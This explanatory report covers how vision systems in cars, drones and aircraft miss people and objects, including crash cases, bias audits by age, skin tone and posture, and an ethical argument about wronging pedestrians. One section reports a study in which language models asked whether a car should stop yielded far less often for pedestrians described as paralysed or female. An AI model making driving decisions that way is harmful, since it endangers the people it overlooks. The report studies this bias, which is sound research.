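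An aircraft on a collision course also hardly moves in the image. Suppose both aircraft fly straight at constant speed. If v is the velocity of the other aircraft relative to the camera and T is the time left before they collide, its position relative to the camera is −vT. As T shrinks, the distance shrinks but the direction stays the same, so the other aircraft stays at one point in the image and slowly grows. An aircraft that will pass 500 metres to one side drifts across the image at about 22 pixels per second when it is 2 kilometres away, so software that looks for movement will pick it out before an aircraft on a collision course.

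The steady direction also makes misses persist. A smear on the lens that covers the other aircraft will keep covering it until the aircraft appears large enough to extend past the smear. Similarly, an aircraft in front of a distant patch of textured cloud stays in front of it. Extra frames therefore help little, as with persistent conditions on the road.

James, Ford and Molloy (2019), in *A Novel Technique for Rejecting Non-Aircraft Artefacts*, tested a detector on real flights in which a Cessna 172 and a camera-carrying drone flew almost on a collision course. The Cessna was above the horizon, against sky and cloud. The detector found the Cessna at 2,445 metres on average, with the threshold set so that there were no false alarms. A step that suppresses cloud texture and similar clutter accounted for 218 metres of that distance.

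*Below Horizon Aircraft Detection Using Deep Learning for Vision-Based Sense and Avoid* (2019) covers the harder case, where the other aircraft has terrain behind it. In head-on encounters, the average detection range was 1,560 metres, again without false alarms. The difference is consistent with terrain hiding aircraft better than sky does, but it may have other causes because the two studies used different detectors.

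At a closing speed of 100 metres per second, 2,445 metres gives 24 seconds of warning and 1,560 metres gives 16. FAA guidance allows 12.5 seconds for a pilot to notice another aircraft, recognise the danger and move out of the way. The average encounter leaves enough time even against terrain, but some leave much less. In four recordings that also showed a moving car, the below-horizon system never misclassified the car as an aircraft, and it detected the aircraft at 1,923 metres on average. The reported uncertainty implies that single encounters typically differed from that average by about 850 metres, and a detection 850 metres closer than average would leave about 11 seconds.

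The recordings in the same study that come closest to a steady collision course are two in which the other aircraft barely moved in the image. The average range was 1,972 metres. But in both, the camera aircraft was following the other aircraft, which was gradually pulling away, and the researchers played the video backwards to imitate an approach. Two encounters filmed from behind can't establish how well the system would handle a real approach.

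Estimating a miss rate would take more than these ranges. A tester would have to set a minimum warning time and count the encounters, across many types of aircraft and backgrounds, in which the system failed to meet it. A threshold that causes no false alarms on a short test flight may still cause some over a thousand hours, and raising it would shorten the ranges. Detectors have improved since 2019, but a newer network using this camera would still have only about nine pixels across the wingspan at 2 kilometres.

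### The December 2024 drone crashes

On 16 December 2024, two of Amazon's MK30 delivery drones crashed four minutes apart at the company's test range in Pendleton, Oregon. One was 66 metres up and the other 56 when their software shut down all six propellers on each. Faulty lidar readings had indicated that the drones were on the ground, according to Bloomberg's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025). Without air resistance, an object dropped from 66 metres hits the ground in 3.7 seconds at about 130 km/h.

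The NTSB attributed the accident to "an improper altitude indication from a recent software update", as copied in RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*. The software update and the wrong altitude are well established, but the role of rain is less certain. Bloomberg reported, citing NTSB documents, that the drones were flying in light rain and that the update had made the lidar more prone to errors in rain. But FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* says the NTSB's final report found no rain in the area that day. The official record lists the weather as "visual", which describes visibility and cloud and doesn't rule out a shower.

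Amazon's previous model, the MK27, had two metal prongs underneath that were pushed in when it touched the ground. One of Bloomberg's unnamed sources said that the software registered a landing only if two of the three sensors (the lidar and the two prongs) indicated one. Amazon removed the prongs from the MK30. The company called Bloomberg's report misleading, said that it had found other ways to replicate the removed sensors, and called it irresponsible to assume that the prongs would have prevented the crashes. But if the two-out-of-three rule worked as described, a false lidar reading at 66 metres could not have cut the power unless a prong had failed at the same time.

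Both drones that crashed were running the updated software, which also shows how quickly a shared fault can recur. Amazon paused its flights in January 2025 because dust around its Phoenix site could also disturb the sensors and, in "extremely rare cases", produce a wrong altitude. The FAA approved changes to the altitude system that March. Amazon says the drone now uses several sensor inputs so that one bad lidar reading can't cause an accident, but it declined to explain how.

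### Carts, cranes and cables

Later MK30 accidents involved obstacles, and for most of them it isn't clear whether the drone's sensors failed. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025) describes a test in clear weather in February 2025, in which Amazon staff put a cart in the delivery area and then flew another drone above the MK30. The MK30 detected the other drone and descended to avoid it, but hit the cart. It came to rest, made an unplanned climb and crashed. The NTSB gives the probable cause as failure to keep clear of an obstacle, which could mean that the software missed the cart, or that it detected the cart but didn't allow for it while avoiding the other drone.

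In October 2025, two MK30 drones on delivery flights near Tolleson, Arizona, hit the same crane. According to NTSB Reports (2025), an independent site that republishes the agency's records, Amazon's ground crew scanned the area for obstacles from a rooftop at about 6:58 and found none. Between 7:30 and 8:00, workers raised the crane to about 60 metres, close to the drones' planned altitude. The first drone hit it at 9:49. The second took off more than seven minutes after that collision and hit the crane too.

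Visibility was 16 kilometres, so the weather didn't hide the crane. The record doesn't include a cause, but the drones may have relied on the scan rather than their own sensors while cruising. Amazon routinely scanned once in the morning and again around midday, so a new crane could go unnoticed for hours. The second collision also suggests a communication failure, because someone could have grounded the second drone in the seven minutes between the collisions.

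Cables have caused two further accidents. On 18 November 2025, an MK30 clipped an internet cable as it climbed away from a garden in Waco, Texas, and then made what Amazon calls a safe contingent landing. On 20 November 2026, another crashed after it delivered a bottle of shampoo to a garden in Huntington Woods, Michigan (Jackson and Cooper, 2026, *Amazon drone crashes into garage after delivering shampoo*). It had struck a fibre-optic cable while climbing and lost a propeller, according to The Machine Record's *An Amazon Prime Air delivery drone struck a fiber-optic cable*. It came down on a neighbour's roof and became tangled in power lines. The FAA and the NTSB are investigating, according to Aviation Week's *Amazon Crash Focuses Attention On Drone Delivery Expansion Plans*.

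Thin cables are a plausible blind spot. From 10 metres away, a cable one centimetre thick is less than two pixels wide in an image from the camera used for the table above. A lidar with rows of pulses 0.2 degrees apart leaves gaps of 3.5 centimetres at that distance, so a cable parallel to the rows can fit between them. These figures are illustrative and don't describe the MK30's own sensors. A climbing drone also needs sensors that cover the space above it.

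The cable collisions in Waco and Huntington Woods don't give a miss rate without the number of times drones avoided cables, and investigators haven't established that the sensors missed the cable in either accident. Someone who had described the blind spot as "thin cables over gardens" after Waco could count Huntington Woods as a new case that fits, but not every collision fits that description. AeroXplorer's *Amazon Prime Air MK30 Drone Strikes Richardson Texas Apartment Building* reports that an MK30 also hit an apartment building in Richardson, Texas, and a building is not hard to see. Amazon was still investigating the cause.

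### How the risk differs from road traffic

A missed detection in the air often leaves more time to respond than one on the road. An airliner 6 kilometres from the runway is about 85 seconds from reaching it, whereas the car in the earlier example had about one second to spare. If the system finds no runway, the aircraft can break off the approach, climb and try again, which pilots call a go-around.

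Finding the wrong runway can be worse than finding none, because a go-around helps only if someone notices the problem. Human pilots make this mistake too. In July 2017, an Air Canada crew approaching San Francisco at night lined up with a taxiway where four airliners were waiting. The runway next to theirs was closed and dark, and they mistook their own runway for the closed one and the taxiway for their runway. They went around, but came within about 18 metres of the ground. A camera system could make a similar error at an airport with parallel runways.

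Avoiding another aircraft on a collision course requires a prompt turn, climb or descent, so a go-around does not help. A drone whose software has switched off its propellers cannot maneuver.

Serious accidents are rarer in the air than on the road, but a single one can kill hundreds of people. Regulators expect a failure that would destroy an airliner to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. By the 3/n rule, showing this through flying alone would take about three billion hours without such a failure. Developers therefore have to rely more on simulation and on arguments about how the system works. If the simulated images leave out a condition, it may go untested until an aircraft encounters it in flight.

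Delivery drones crash more often and do less damage each time, but the damage can affect people who had not chosen the risk. The roof in Huntington Woods belonged to a neighbour of the household that had ordered the shampoo. Pedestrians don't choose which cars pass them either, but they can look before stepping into the road, while people in a garden have little reason to watch for a falling drone.

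The MK30's design keeps some distance between the drone and the customer. Amazon built the MK27 with enclosed propellers so it could land in gardens, whereas the MK30 has more exposed propellers and drops its packages from about 4 metres up. In an emergency, though, the MK30 has to land wherever it is, using its cameras and other sensors to find a spot with nobody in it. Amazon tests this with blocked landing areas and fog, according to FLYING. The cart, crane and cable accidents injured nobody, but they don't show how often the software would miss a person lying on a lawn.

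## Which people and property are detected less well

Differential detection means that a system misses some kinds of people or property more often than others under the same traffic or flight conditions. The conditions have to match because light, distance and weather also affect detection. For example, a detector might miss more children than adults only because the test photographs of children were taken on darker streets.

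The usual measure is the miss-rate gap, which is one group's miss rate minus another's, in percentage points. A detector that misses 10 of 200 adults (5%) and 8 of 40 children (20%) has a gap of 15 points and misses children four times as often as adults. Both figures are useful, because a detector that misses 60% of adults and 75% of children also has a gap of 15 points but is too unreliable to use for either group.

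Researchers usually can't compare false alarms between groups in the same way. Someone can label the age of a missed child in a photograph, but when a detector draws a box around a tree, the box contains no person to label. Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, rule out fairness measures based on false alarms for this reason. Average precision does count false alarms, so anyone who reports it by group needs a rule for assigning them to groups, and the rule can distort the comparison. Suppose a detector finds everyone in a group of 400 and everyone in a group of 100, and the same 10 false alarms count against both. Precision is then 98% for the larger group and 91% for the smaller one.

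### Skin tone and loose boxes

Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern (2019), in *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection*, labeled pedestrians in BDD100K by skin tone. They used the Fitzpatrick scale, which sorts skin into six types by how easily it burns, and compared types 1 to 3 with types 4 to 6. Labels for small images were inconsistent, even when the same person labeled an image again, so the researchers kept only pedestrians whose bounding boxes covered at least 10,000 pixels. That left 387 lighter-skinned and 100 darker-skinned people in the test set.

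They scored eight detectors, all trained on the COCO photo collection, by average precision:

| Overlap required between predicted and true box | Lighter skin | Darker skin |
|---|---|---|
| At least half | 92.0% | 91.4% |
| At least three quarters | 67.1% | 55.9% |

The 11-point difference in the second row reflects less accurate boxes around darker-skinned people, not a higher miss rate. With the looser requirement, the two groups scored almost the same, so the detectors found both about equally well. An inaccurate box can still lead to harm. For example, if a car estimates distance from box height, a box that is 10% too short makes a person 40 metres away seem about 4 metres farther off.

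The difference may also be partly chance. Wilson and colleagues estimate that a score based on 100 people could be off by 17 points, and one based on 387 people by 8. They calculate that confirming a true gap of 5 points would take about 4,000 darker-skinned and 12,000 lighter-skinned pedestrians. The gap did appear in all eight detectors and in the larger training set, but the detectors were tested on the same 100 people, so their results aren't independent.

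Some of the gap may come from how annotators drew the boxes. COCO's boxes for people generally leave out umbrellas and suitcases, while BDD100K's often include them. One detector design had a gap of 9.5 points under the strict requirement when trained on COCO and 6.3 points when trained on BDD100K itself. Partly hidden pedestrians don't explain the rest, because the average gap grew slightly, to 12.5 points, when the researchers removed them. Darkness doesn't seem to explain it either, because the darker-skinned group scored higher at night, though that group contained only 15 people.

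In this study, one detector's precision was 2.8 points lower for darker-skinned people over all hours, using a score averaged across several overlap requirements. Khoshkdahan and colleagues mistakenly cite this as 2.8% lower precision in low light.

### Forty-one children

*Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (Brandão, 2019) measured miss rates directly. Brandão added age and gender labels to the test images of the INRIA Person Dataset, which contains photographs of people in streets and other urban places, and used the published results of 33 detectors on those images. He included only pedestrians who were fairly close and at most partly hidden.

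Of the 33 detectors, 27, including all of the best 24, missed children more often than adults. The gap averaged 4 percentage points across all 33 and 7 across the best 24. (The paper gives these as "0.04" and "0.07 percentage points", but its ratios only make sense if they are fractions.) The detectors missed women about 1 percentage point more often than men, a difference that was not statistically significant.

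The test set included 589 people, about 41 of them (7%) children, so a 4-point gap amounts to one or two children per detector. The statistical test treats the detectors as the sample, so it is good evidence that these children were harder to find but much weaker evidence about children in general. Most of the detectors also predate the neural networks that cars use now. The two neural networks tested had a gap of 11 points, which could easily be luck with so few children.

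The most accurate detector in Brandão's comparison detected children much less well than adults, yet it found more of the children than the second most accurate one did. A developer who looked only at the gap between children and adults might have picked the one that found fewer children. Brandão's point about choosing a detector also applies to larger studies.

### Eight detectors and a figure that changed

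A team including Jie Zhang of King's College London tested eight newer detectors on 8,311 images from four driving datasets. The images had 20,115 age labels, 16,070 gender labels and 3,513 skin-tone labels. All eight detectors missed children far more often than they missed adults.

| Detector | Adults missed | Children missed | Gap (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade R-CNN | 5.1% | 26.6% | 21.4 | 5.2 |
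| Faster R-CNN | 5.2% | 26.1% | 20.8 | 5.0 |
| YOLOX | 12.6% | 42.5% | 29.8 | 3.4 |
| RetinaNet | 14.4% | 44.3% | 30.0 | 3.1 |
| MGAN | 33.6% | 46.5% | 13.0 | 1.4 |
| ALFNet | 36.6% | 53.5% | 16.9 | 1.5 |
| CSP | 37.7% | 50.4% | 12.7 | 1.3 |
| PRNet | 44.7% | 61.3% | 16.6 | 1.4 |
| Average | 23.8% | 43.9% | 20.1 | 1.8 |

The gaps, including the headline figure of 20%, are in percentage points. In relative terms, detectors miss children nearly twice as often as adults on average, and the two most accurate detectors miss them about five times as often. CSP has the smallest gap, but it misses about twice as many children as Faster R-CNN.

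The percentages are consistent with a total of 591 children, about 3% of the people with age labels. That is a much larger sample than 41, and the gap appeared in all four datasets. Some of the smaller comparisons are less reliable. Detectors missed 63% of children at night and 41% by day, but the night figure is based on 71 children, and the figures for rain seem to be based on 20.

The average difference in miss rates between men and women was 1.2 points, which was not significant. The difference was close to zero by day. At night, all eight detectors missed women more often than men, by 3.4 points on average, and the difference was significant for six of them. Nobody seems to have established why.

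The skin-tone result changed between versions of the study. The first version reported that detectors missed darker-skinned pedestrians more often than lighter-skinned ones, by 7.52 percentage points. The later version reported that they missed lighter-skinned pedestrians more often, by 0.44 points. A King's College London press release, *Driverless cars worse at detecting children and darker-skinned pedestrians say scientists* (2023), gave the earlier figure as just over 7.5%, and the release was still on the university's website two years later.

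Results for dry weather, which both versions break down by detector, show where the change came from:

| Detector | Darker skin, first version | Lighter skin, first version | Darker skin, later version | Lighter skin, later version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOX | 33.7% | 6.5% | 3.5% | 4.2% |
| RetinaNet | 33.2% | 8.8% | 3.8% | 6.6% |
| Average of the other six | 33.5% | 32.2% | 33.3% | 32.2% |

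Almost all of the difference came from two detectors, YOLOX and RetinaNet. The other six hardly changed, so new skin-tone labels can't explain it. YOLOX's miss rate for men in dry weather also fell, from 27.5% to 9.6%, and RetinaNet's halved, while no other detector's changed by more than 5 percentage points. The team most likely ran or scored those two detectors wrongly at first and then corrected the mistake.

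The press release also said that the disadvantage for darker-skinned people grows in poor light, but in the later version, detectors missed lighter-skinned people more often at night, by 3.2 points.

The correction doesn't prove that skin tone makes no difference. The 3,513 skin-tone labels match those Wilson and colleagues collected for BDD100K's training images, both in total number and in the size of each group, so the two studies are not independent. Both cover only large, clearly visible pedestrians. The pedestrians hardest for a car to detect appear small and dim, and nobody can label their skin tone reliably. There is currently little evidence that detectors miss darker-skinned pedestrians more often, but a good deal that they miss children more often.

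### Why a child is harder to detect

Part of the gap for children is plain geometry. An object's height in a camera image, in pixels, is

focal length × real height / distance

where the focal length is also in pixels. With a focal length of 2,000 pixels, an adult 1.75 metres tall and 40 metres away is 88 pixels tall in the image. A child of 1.1 metres at the same distance is 55 pixels tall. If the child is narrower in the same proportion, she covers only about 40% of the area the adult does, and a lidar gets about 40% as many points from her.

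Suppose a detector reliably detects people once they are 88 pixels tall in the image (an invented figure). It can then detect the adult from 40 metres away but the child only from 25 metres. The table applies this example to a car travelling at 48 km/h, using the stopping formula from Vassilev and colleagues with a one-second reaction time.

| | Adult | Child |
|---|---|---|
| Height in the image at 40 m | 88 pixels | 55 pixels |
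| Distance at which the detector finds them | 40 m | 25 m |
| Speed on reaching them, dry road | Stops 14 m short | Just under 10 km/h |
| Speed on reaching them, wet road | About 25 km/h | About 40 km/h |

The King's College team found that both children and missed pedestrians tend to have small bounding boxes, which fits this explanation. A researcher could control for size by comparing children with adults who are equally tall in the image, such as a child at 25 metres and an adult at 40. If the gap disappeared, that would suggest to an engineer that a sharper camera or a slower car would help. The result would explain the risk to children but wouldn't reduce it, because a child at 40 metres would still look smaller than an adult at the same distance.

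Size may not be the only reason children are detected less well. Brandão suggests that they are harder to detect because they run, play and bend down to pick things up, and because few of them appear in the data. He tested only nearby pedestrians, partly to reduce the effect of size, and a gap remained. However, a nearby child is still smaller than a nearby adult. Neither audit compares children and adults of equal height in the image, so the share of the gap that comes from size is unknown.

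### Standing still, facing sideways, legs hidden

Posture affects detection in adults as well. Khoshkdahan and colleagues tested eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians from 31 European cities. The dataset marks 17 points on each body, such as knees and elbows, and records whether each point is visible and which direction the person faced. Software used the points to determine whether a person's legs were together or apart and whether an elbow was bent.

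At a confidence threshold of 0.25, the detectors missed 22.5% of pedestrians on average. The gaps below are also averages over the eight detectors.

| Missed more often | Compared with | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Hip, knee or ankle hidden | Same joint visible | 21.1 |
| Shoulder, elbow or wrist hidden | Same joint visible | 12.2 |
| Eye, ear or nose hidden | Same feature visible | 4.7 |
| Legs straight and together | Legs apart or a knee bent | 6.8 |
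| Elbows straight | An elbow bent | 4.9 |
| Seen from the side | Seen from behind | 6.3 |
| Seen from the side | Seen from the front | 3.0 |

Several of these gaps in detection affect people whom a car particularly needs to notice. A parked car often hides the lower half of a person about to step out from behind it. Someone crossing the road appears from the side, and someone waiting at the kerb usually stands with legs together.

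Scarcity in the data doesn't explain all of this. Straight elbows were three times as common as bent ones in this dataset, yet the detectors missed people with straight elbows more often. The detectors were trained on other datasets, but bent elbows probably aren't the norm in those either. Size doesn't explain the gaps, since all the same groups were missed more often even among pedestrians more than 110 pixels tall. Some of the gap for standing people could arise because people waiting at a crossing tend to stand close together and hide one another more than people walking do.

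The gaps also depend on the threshold. These are the results for YOLOv12-X, a large general-purpose detector:

| Confidence threshold | All pedestrians missed | Gap for legs together (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5% | 4.6 |
| 0.25 | 18.9% | 12.1 |
| 0.5 | 27.5% | 14.8 |
| 0.75 | 51.3% | 15.7 |

The detector gives standing people lower scores, so raising the threshold makes it miss a larger share of them than of other people. A company that raises the threshold to reduce phantom braking may therefore unintentionally widen this gap in detection.

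The most accurate detector in this test, a version of Cascade R-CNN, also had the smallest gaps. In the study of age, however, the detectors that missed the fewest people overall had larger gaps for children, measured in percentage points, than the four weakest detectors. Detection may be improving faster for people in unusual postures than for small people, but the two studies used different images, so the comparison is rough.

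### Wheelchairs, canes and walkers

None of these audits has labels for wheelchairs, canes or walkers, so none measures a miss-rate gap for the people who use them, but there are reasons to expect one. A person sitting in a wheelchair is perhaps 1.3 metres tall, which at 40 metres is 65 pixels in the camera from the size example. A car bonnet that hides a standing adult's legs hides much more of someone who is sitting down. A wheelchair also changes the outline of the body, and most driving datasets contain few wheelchairs.

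*PMMA* (Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau, 2026) presents the best recent dataset of people using mobility aids, recorded in a car park in Montreal. The dataset has more than 28,000 labelled images and nine categories, including people with canes, people walking or resting with a walker, and people pushing someone in a wheelchair. According to Liu and colleagues, no earlier public dataset showed people with such a range of mobility aids in real outdoor conditions. The earlier datasets they list include one filmed indoors at a hospital, one generated by computer, and one that has 2,800 images and isn't public.

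They trained seven detectors on the new images. YOLOX had the best average precision over all nine categories, 49.5%, averaged over looser and stricter requirements for how much a predicted box must overlap the true one. When the boxes had to overlap by only half, Faster R-CNN did best, with 73.9%. These low scores mostly don't measure what a car needs. Labelling a person with a walker as a person with a cane counts as an error, though a car would have to stop for either. Size again made a large difference, with YOLOX scoring 49.0% on large objects and 14.8% on those covering less than about 32 by 32 pixels. A wheelchair user 60 metres from the camera in the size example would be about that small.

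The recordings also differ considerably from traffic. The camera was on a pole 4 metres up and looked down on the whole wheelchair, while a car's camera is much lower and parked cars often block its view. Graduate students played the users, with three wheelchairs, two walkers and two canes, all on one day. People who use a wheelchair every day sit and move differently, and many have chairs fitted to them. The test footage came from the same car park as the training footage, and partly from the same video. The dataset is therefore almost useless for measuring how often cars miss disabled pedestrians, and the true gap in miss rates between them and other pedestrians could be large or close to zero.

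### From research detectors to cars

All of these tests ran research detectors on single images. Carmakers don't publish the details of their detectors. In the King's College London press release, Zhang argues that carmakers' detectors probably have the same biases, because companies usually build on the same open-source systems.

That is plausible for the gap between children and adults, because children look smaller than adults to any camera at the same distance. It is less convincing for the other gaps. Companies train on their own data, and no company could run a driverless taxi on a detector that missed a third of adults. Brandão adds that many automated vehicles use lidar, and that a car has repeated chances to detect the same pedestrian as it gets closer. The later chances should help with a child, who appears larger in each successive image. For a complete car, the gap would often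 mean later detection, as in the size example, and none of the audits measures that.

The clearest evidence from tests of complete cars concerns clothing. In Kidd and Spivey's night tests, two of the three car models never slowed for a mannequin wearing reflective strips like those roadworkers wear. A similar experiment could settle much of the argument about whether age and disability affect detection. A tester could move a child mannequin, a seated one and an adult one across the same road in the same light, and record how far away the car was when it began to brake for each.

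### When the car detects everyone but doesn't stop for everyone

A car can detect every pedestrian and still treat them unequally, as human drivers do. *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* (Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites American research in which Black pedestrians waited about 32% longer than white pedestrians for a driver to yield. UT Austin's *Unyielding Bias* describes a project that filmed more than 20,000 pedestrian crossings at two Austin intersections to find out whether drivers respond differently to different people and what happens if software learns the pattern.

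Some developers want language models to make driving decisions because the models have learned a lot about traffic in general. Yoldas and colleagues tested whether the models have also learned prejudices. They took 3,157 written descriptions of real scenes in which a pedestrian was about to cross and added a detail about the pedestrian, such as gender, age or disability, without changing anything else. They then asked each model whether the car should stop.

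The results varied greatly between models. Qwen-3, a small open model, stopped for 92% of pedestrians when the description didn't mention gender, for 61% of those described as female, and for 10% of those described as paralysed. Llama-3.1 stopped for 95% of paralysed pedestrians and at least 99.6% of those with any other disability. GPT-4o stopped nearly every time, with differences of around half a percentage point.

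Only the added detail changed, so it must have caused the different answers, but the reason is less clear. A model may have treated the crossing as unlikely because a paralysed person can't walk into the road. The car would drive on whether the cause was this mistake about wheelchairs or hostility to the people who use them.

The second experiment tested four vision-language models on photographs, and its results are harder to interpret. The researchers couldn't change a pedestrian's skin tone and keep the rest of the photograph the same, so they relied on each model's own labels. They first asked each model whether the pedestrian meant to cross and whether the car had to stop for that. If both answers were yes, they asked whether the car should stop, and separately asked for the pedestrian's likely gender, skin tone and other characteristics. Qwen-2.5-VL answered that the car should stop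 for 7% of the pedestrians it labeled fair-skinned and for none of those it labeled very dark-skinned. But a dim photograph could make a model both label the skin as darker and change its answer about stopping. Yoldas and colleagues acknowledge that the scene may influence this test.

Both figures for Qwen-2.5-VL are also far too low, since the model had just answered that the car needed to stop. The typical stopping rate ranged from 1% to 30% across the four models, so none of them would be safe to put in charge of a car, even without bias. Apart from GPT-4o, all the models in the study were small enough to run inside a car, with about 7 to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and much stronger models now exist. The study gives companies good reason to test any language model before letting it drive, but it is poor evidence about the cars already on the road.

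Unequal detection and unequal decisions compound each other. If a car detects 98% of one group and stops for 98% of those it detects, it stops for 96% of the group. If both figures are 90% for another group, it stops for 81%. More training pictures would improve only detection. For decisions, Yoldas and colleagues suggest removing personal details from the description before a language model decides. This wouldn't work for detection, because a detector relies on a person's appearance to find them.

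### Loads, low obstacles and pets

A tester could apply the same measure to property by comparing the miss rate for ordinary cars with the rate for trailers, horse boxes or parked vans with ladders sticking out behind. But nobody has published audits of property like those of pedestrians, and most of what is known comes from accidents.

In December 2023, two Waymo cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck a few minutes apart. A tow truck was pulling it backwards, at an angle across two lanes. Waymo said its cars had wrongly predicted how the towed truck would move, which means they had detected it. The following May, an empty Waymo car drove into a wooden utility pole in a Phoenix alley. According to the recall notice, the software could give such a pole a low damage score, in effect treating a collision with it as minor. Waymo also recalled its software in 2025 after low-speed collisions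 with chains and gates across roadways. Chains may be hard to detect because they are thin, like the cables that delivery drones have hit.

Low obstacles are even harder to detect than children because they are smaller. In the camera from the size example, a box 20 centimetres high is 10 pixels tall at 40 metres. A lidar with rows of pulses 0.2 degrees apart would hit it with one or two rows. NHTSA's steel-plate test also gives carmakers a reason to make their cars ignore low objects, because it penalises hard braking for harmless ones. A brick or a fallen exhaust pipe may then look too much like the things the car has learned to drive over.

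A cat 25 centimetres tall is 13 pixels high at 40 metres. In San Francisco in 2023, a Waymo car killed a small dog that ran out from behind a parked vehicle. The company said the car had correctly identified the dog but couldn't avoid it. In October 2025, another Waymo car killed a well-known neighbourhood cat, which the company said had darted under the car as it was pulling away. Sensors on the roof or bumper may not cover the space beneath the car. Detecting an animal there requires another design, such as a sensor underneath or software that tracks whether an animal that went under has come out. These cases don't show how often the cars fail to detect animals.

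### Dark and neglected streets

Detection can vary by place as well as by person. US crash records show a benefit from automatic braking on lit roads but not on unlit ones, so the same pedestrian is probably better protected on a lit street than on an unlit one. If a council leaves street lamps broken in one neighbourhood, the people who walk there after dark bear the extra risk.

Poor street maintenance could have similar effects. Overgrown hedges hide people's legs, and a missing pavement forces people to walk in the road, where software may be less likely to detect them. Worn paint makes crossings harder to recognise. These effects are plausible but remain guesses, because none of the audits records the condition of the street.

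The datasets come from only a few places. BDD100K's images are from New York and the San Francisco Bay Area, and Khoshkdahan and colleagues' are from European cities. A detector could do well on all of them and still do badly at detecting people who walk beside traffic on village roads without street lights or pavements.

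## When a perception failure wrongs someone

Whether a company has wronged a pedestrian its system missed depends on what the company could have known and changed, and on what it owed her. Higher miss rates for children, or for people who walk along unlit roads, don't by themselves show that anybody has acted wrongly. Harm can fall unevenly without anyone being at fault, as when lightning kills more farmers than office workers.

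### Errors, harms, risks and wrongs

Errors, harms, imposed risks and wrongs can each occur without the others. If a detector misses a woman on the pavement and the car drives past her, the detector has made an error but she is unharmed. According to Waymo, its car that killed a dog in San Francisco in 2023 had identified the dog correctly, so that harm involved no detection error. A fleet that can't detect wheelchair users imposes a risk on them even in a year when it hits none. A company wrongs someone when it fails to do what it owes her in particular, which gives her a complaint that a bystander doesn't have.

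Philosophers disagree about whether a risk can wrong someone who never comes to harm. The legal philosopher John Oberdiek argues that it can, because imposing a risk takes away safe options. If someone hides traps along a path, a walker who happens to miss them all has still lost the safe walk she thought she was taking. A critic might answer that she is no worse off and that the trapper has merely behaved badly. The dispute matters less than it might seem for perception software, because a company has to decide whether to release the software before anyone knows who will get hurt, when it has only the risk to justify.

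A right never to face any risk from others would be too strict. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on risk points out, it would forbid driving a car in any town where other people live. Robert Nozick asked how small the probability of a harm must be before imposing that risk no longer violates anyone's rights. He doubted that any cut-off could be defended, since stealing even a pin violates its owner's rights. Sven Ove Hansson holds that everyone has a right not to have others endanger their health or property, but that this right can sometimes be overridden. He calls the question of when it can be overridden the exemption problem.

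### The argument in five premises

We can argue that a perception failure wrongs someone by showing when that right is not overridden. For simplicity, suppose a single company builds and runs the system.

1. The failure raises someone's risk of injury or loss.
2. The extra risk follows a describable pattern.
3. The company could have foreseen it.
4. The company could have reduced it at reasonable cost.
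5. The people exposed neither agreed to the risk nor received compensation for it.

Therefore, the company wrongs those people by running the system.

If all five premises are true, the conclusion is hard to deny. Suppose a taxi company's own tests show that its cars often fail to detect people in wheelchairs, and the company postpones a cheap repair to meet a launch date. Few people would call the first collision bad luck. It is less clear that the argument needs all five premises.

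**Raised risk.** "Raises" must mean raises above the risk a person would face if the company had taken reasonable care. Suppose a landlord fits smoke alarms in nine flats but not the tenth. The tenants of the tenth flat are no worse off than before, but they have a complaint, because an alarm costs very little. A car company has no contract with pedestrians, as a landlord has with tenants, but anyone who sends two-tonne machines past people owes them some care even without a contract. With "raises" defined this way, the premise is necessary.

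A perception failure can wrong someone even if it isn't part of a pattern. Suppose a lidar plug works loose at random, so that a car occasionally fails to detect whoever is in front of it. The company knows this and doesn't fit a one-dollar clip. It has wronged every victim, even though the victims have nothing in common. A pattern makes a failure easier to foresee, and it can give the victims a second complaint, that they carried an unfair share of the risk.

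A pattern of failures may also matter because it can make an accident normal even when it is improbable. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, distinguishes risk based on probability from risk based on normalcy. Two pedestrians might each have a one-in-a-million chance of being hit by a car. The car would hit the first only through a freak combination of faults. The second uses a wheelchair, which the car's software misses at dusk, but her chance of being hit is low because she is rarely out then. Her accident would need no special explanation, so she faces the greater risk by the standard of normalcy, even though the probabilities are equal.

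Whether a perception failure wrongs someone depends partly on whether the company foresaw it or should have. If a new fabric coating hides its wearer from a detector and nobody could have guessed this, the first collision is bad luck, but a second one a month after the company hears of the first is not. A company can also be at fault for a problem it didn't foresee. If it never tests with wheelchairs, it can't use its lack of evidence about them as an excuse.

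The premise is worth keeping, though some people would reject it. They would say that the first victim was wronged too, because she had a right not to be run over, and that foreseeability affects only how much to blame the company. This view has some appeal, but it implies that a careful driver wrongs a pedestrian who faints in front of the car, when that seems to be only bad luck.

**Reasonable precautions.** When a car driving at a sensible speed hits someone who runs out from behind a van, there may have been no reasonable way to prevent it. But the lack of a technical fix isn't always an excuse. A company that delivers shampoo by drone can't defend a crash just by saying that no affordable sensor detects thin cables, because it could have used a van instead. Not operating is one way to reduce the risk, and whether that is reasonable depends on how much benefit people would lose, which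 is more for an ambulance than for a shampoo delivery.

**Agreement and compensation.** A stunt performer who agrees to run in front of test cars has no complaint about the dangers she knew of, but most pedestrians have made no such agreement. Their consent can't be a general requirement, because any resident could then veto every car in town. A fair share of the benefits has to replace consent.

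Compensation is a weaker defence. Suppose a company pays every wheelchair user in a city $500 a year instead of making a cheap repair. They could reasonably object that they never agreed to accept the danger in exchange for money. Payment can nearly make up for a scratched door, but it doesn't make up for a risk of serious injury, at least when the repair is cheap.

With these changes, the argument is that a company wrongs a person if it exposes her to a risk it could have foreseen and reduced at reasonable cost, and she has neither given informed agreement nor received a fair share of the benefits. This covers the victims of the loose plug as well as the wheelchair user. It doesn't yet explain what else is wrong when the risk falls mostly on one group.

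### Is unequal detection discrimination?

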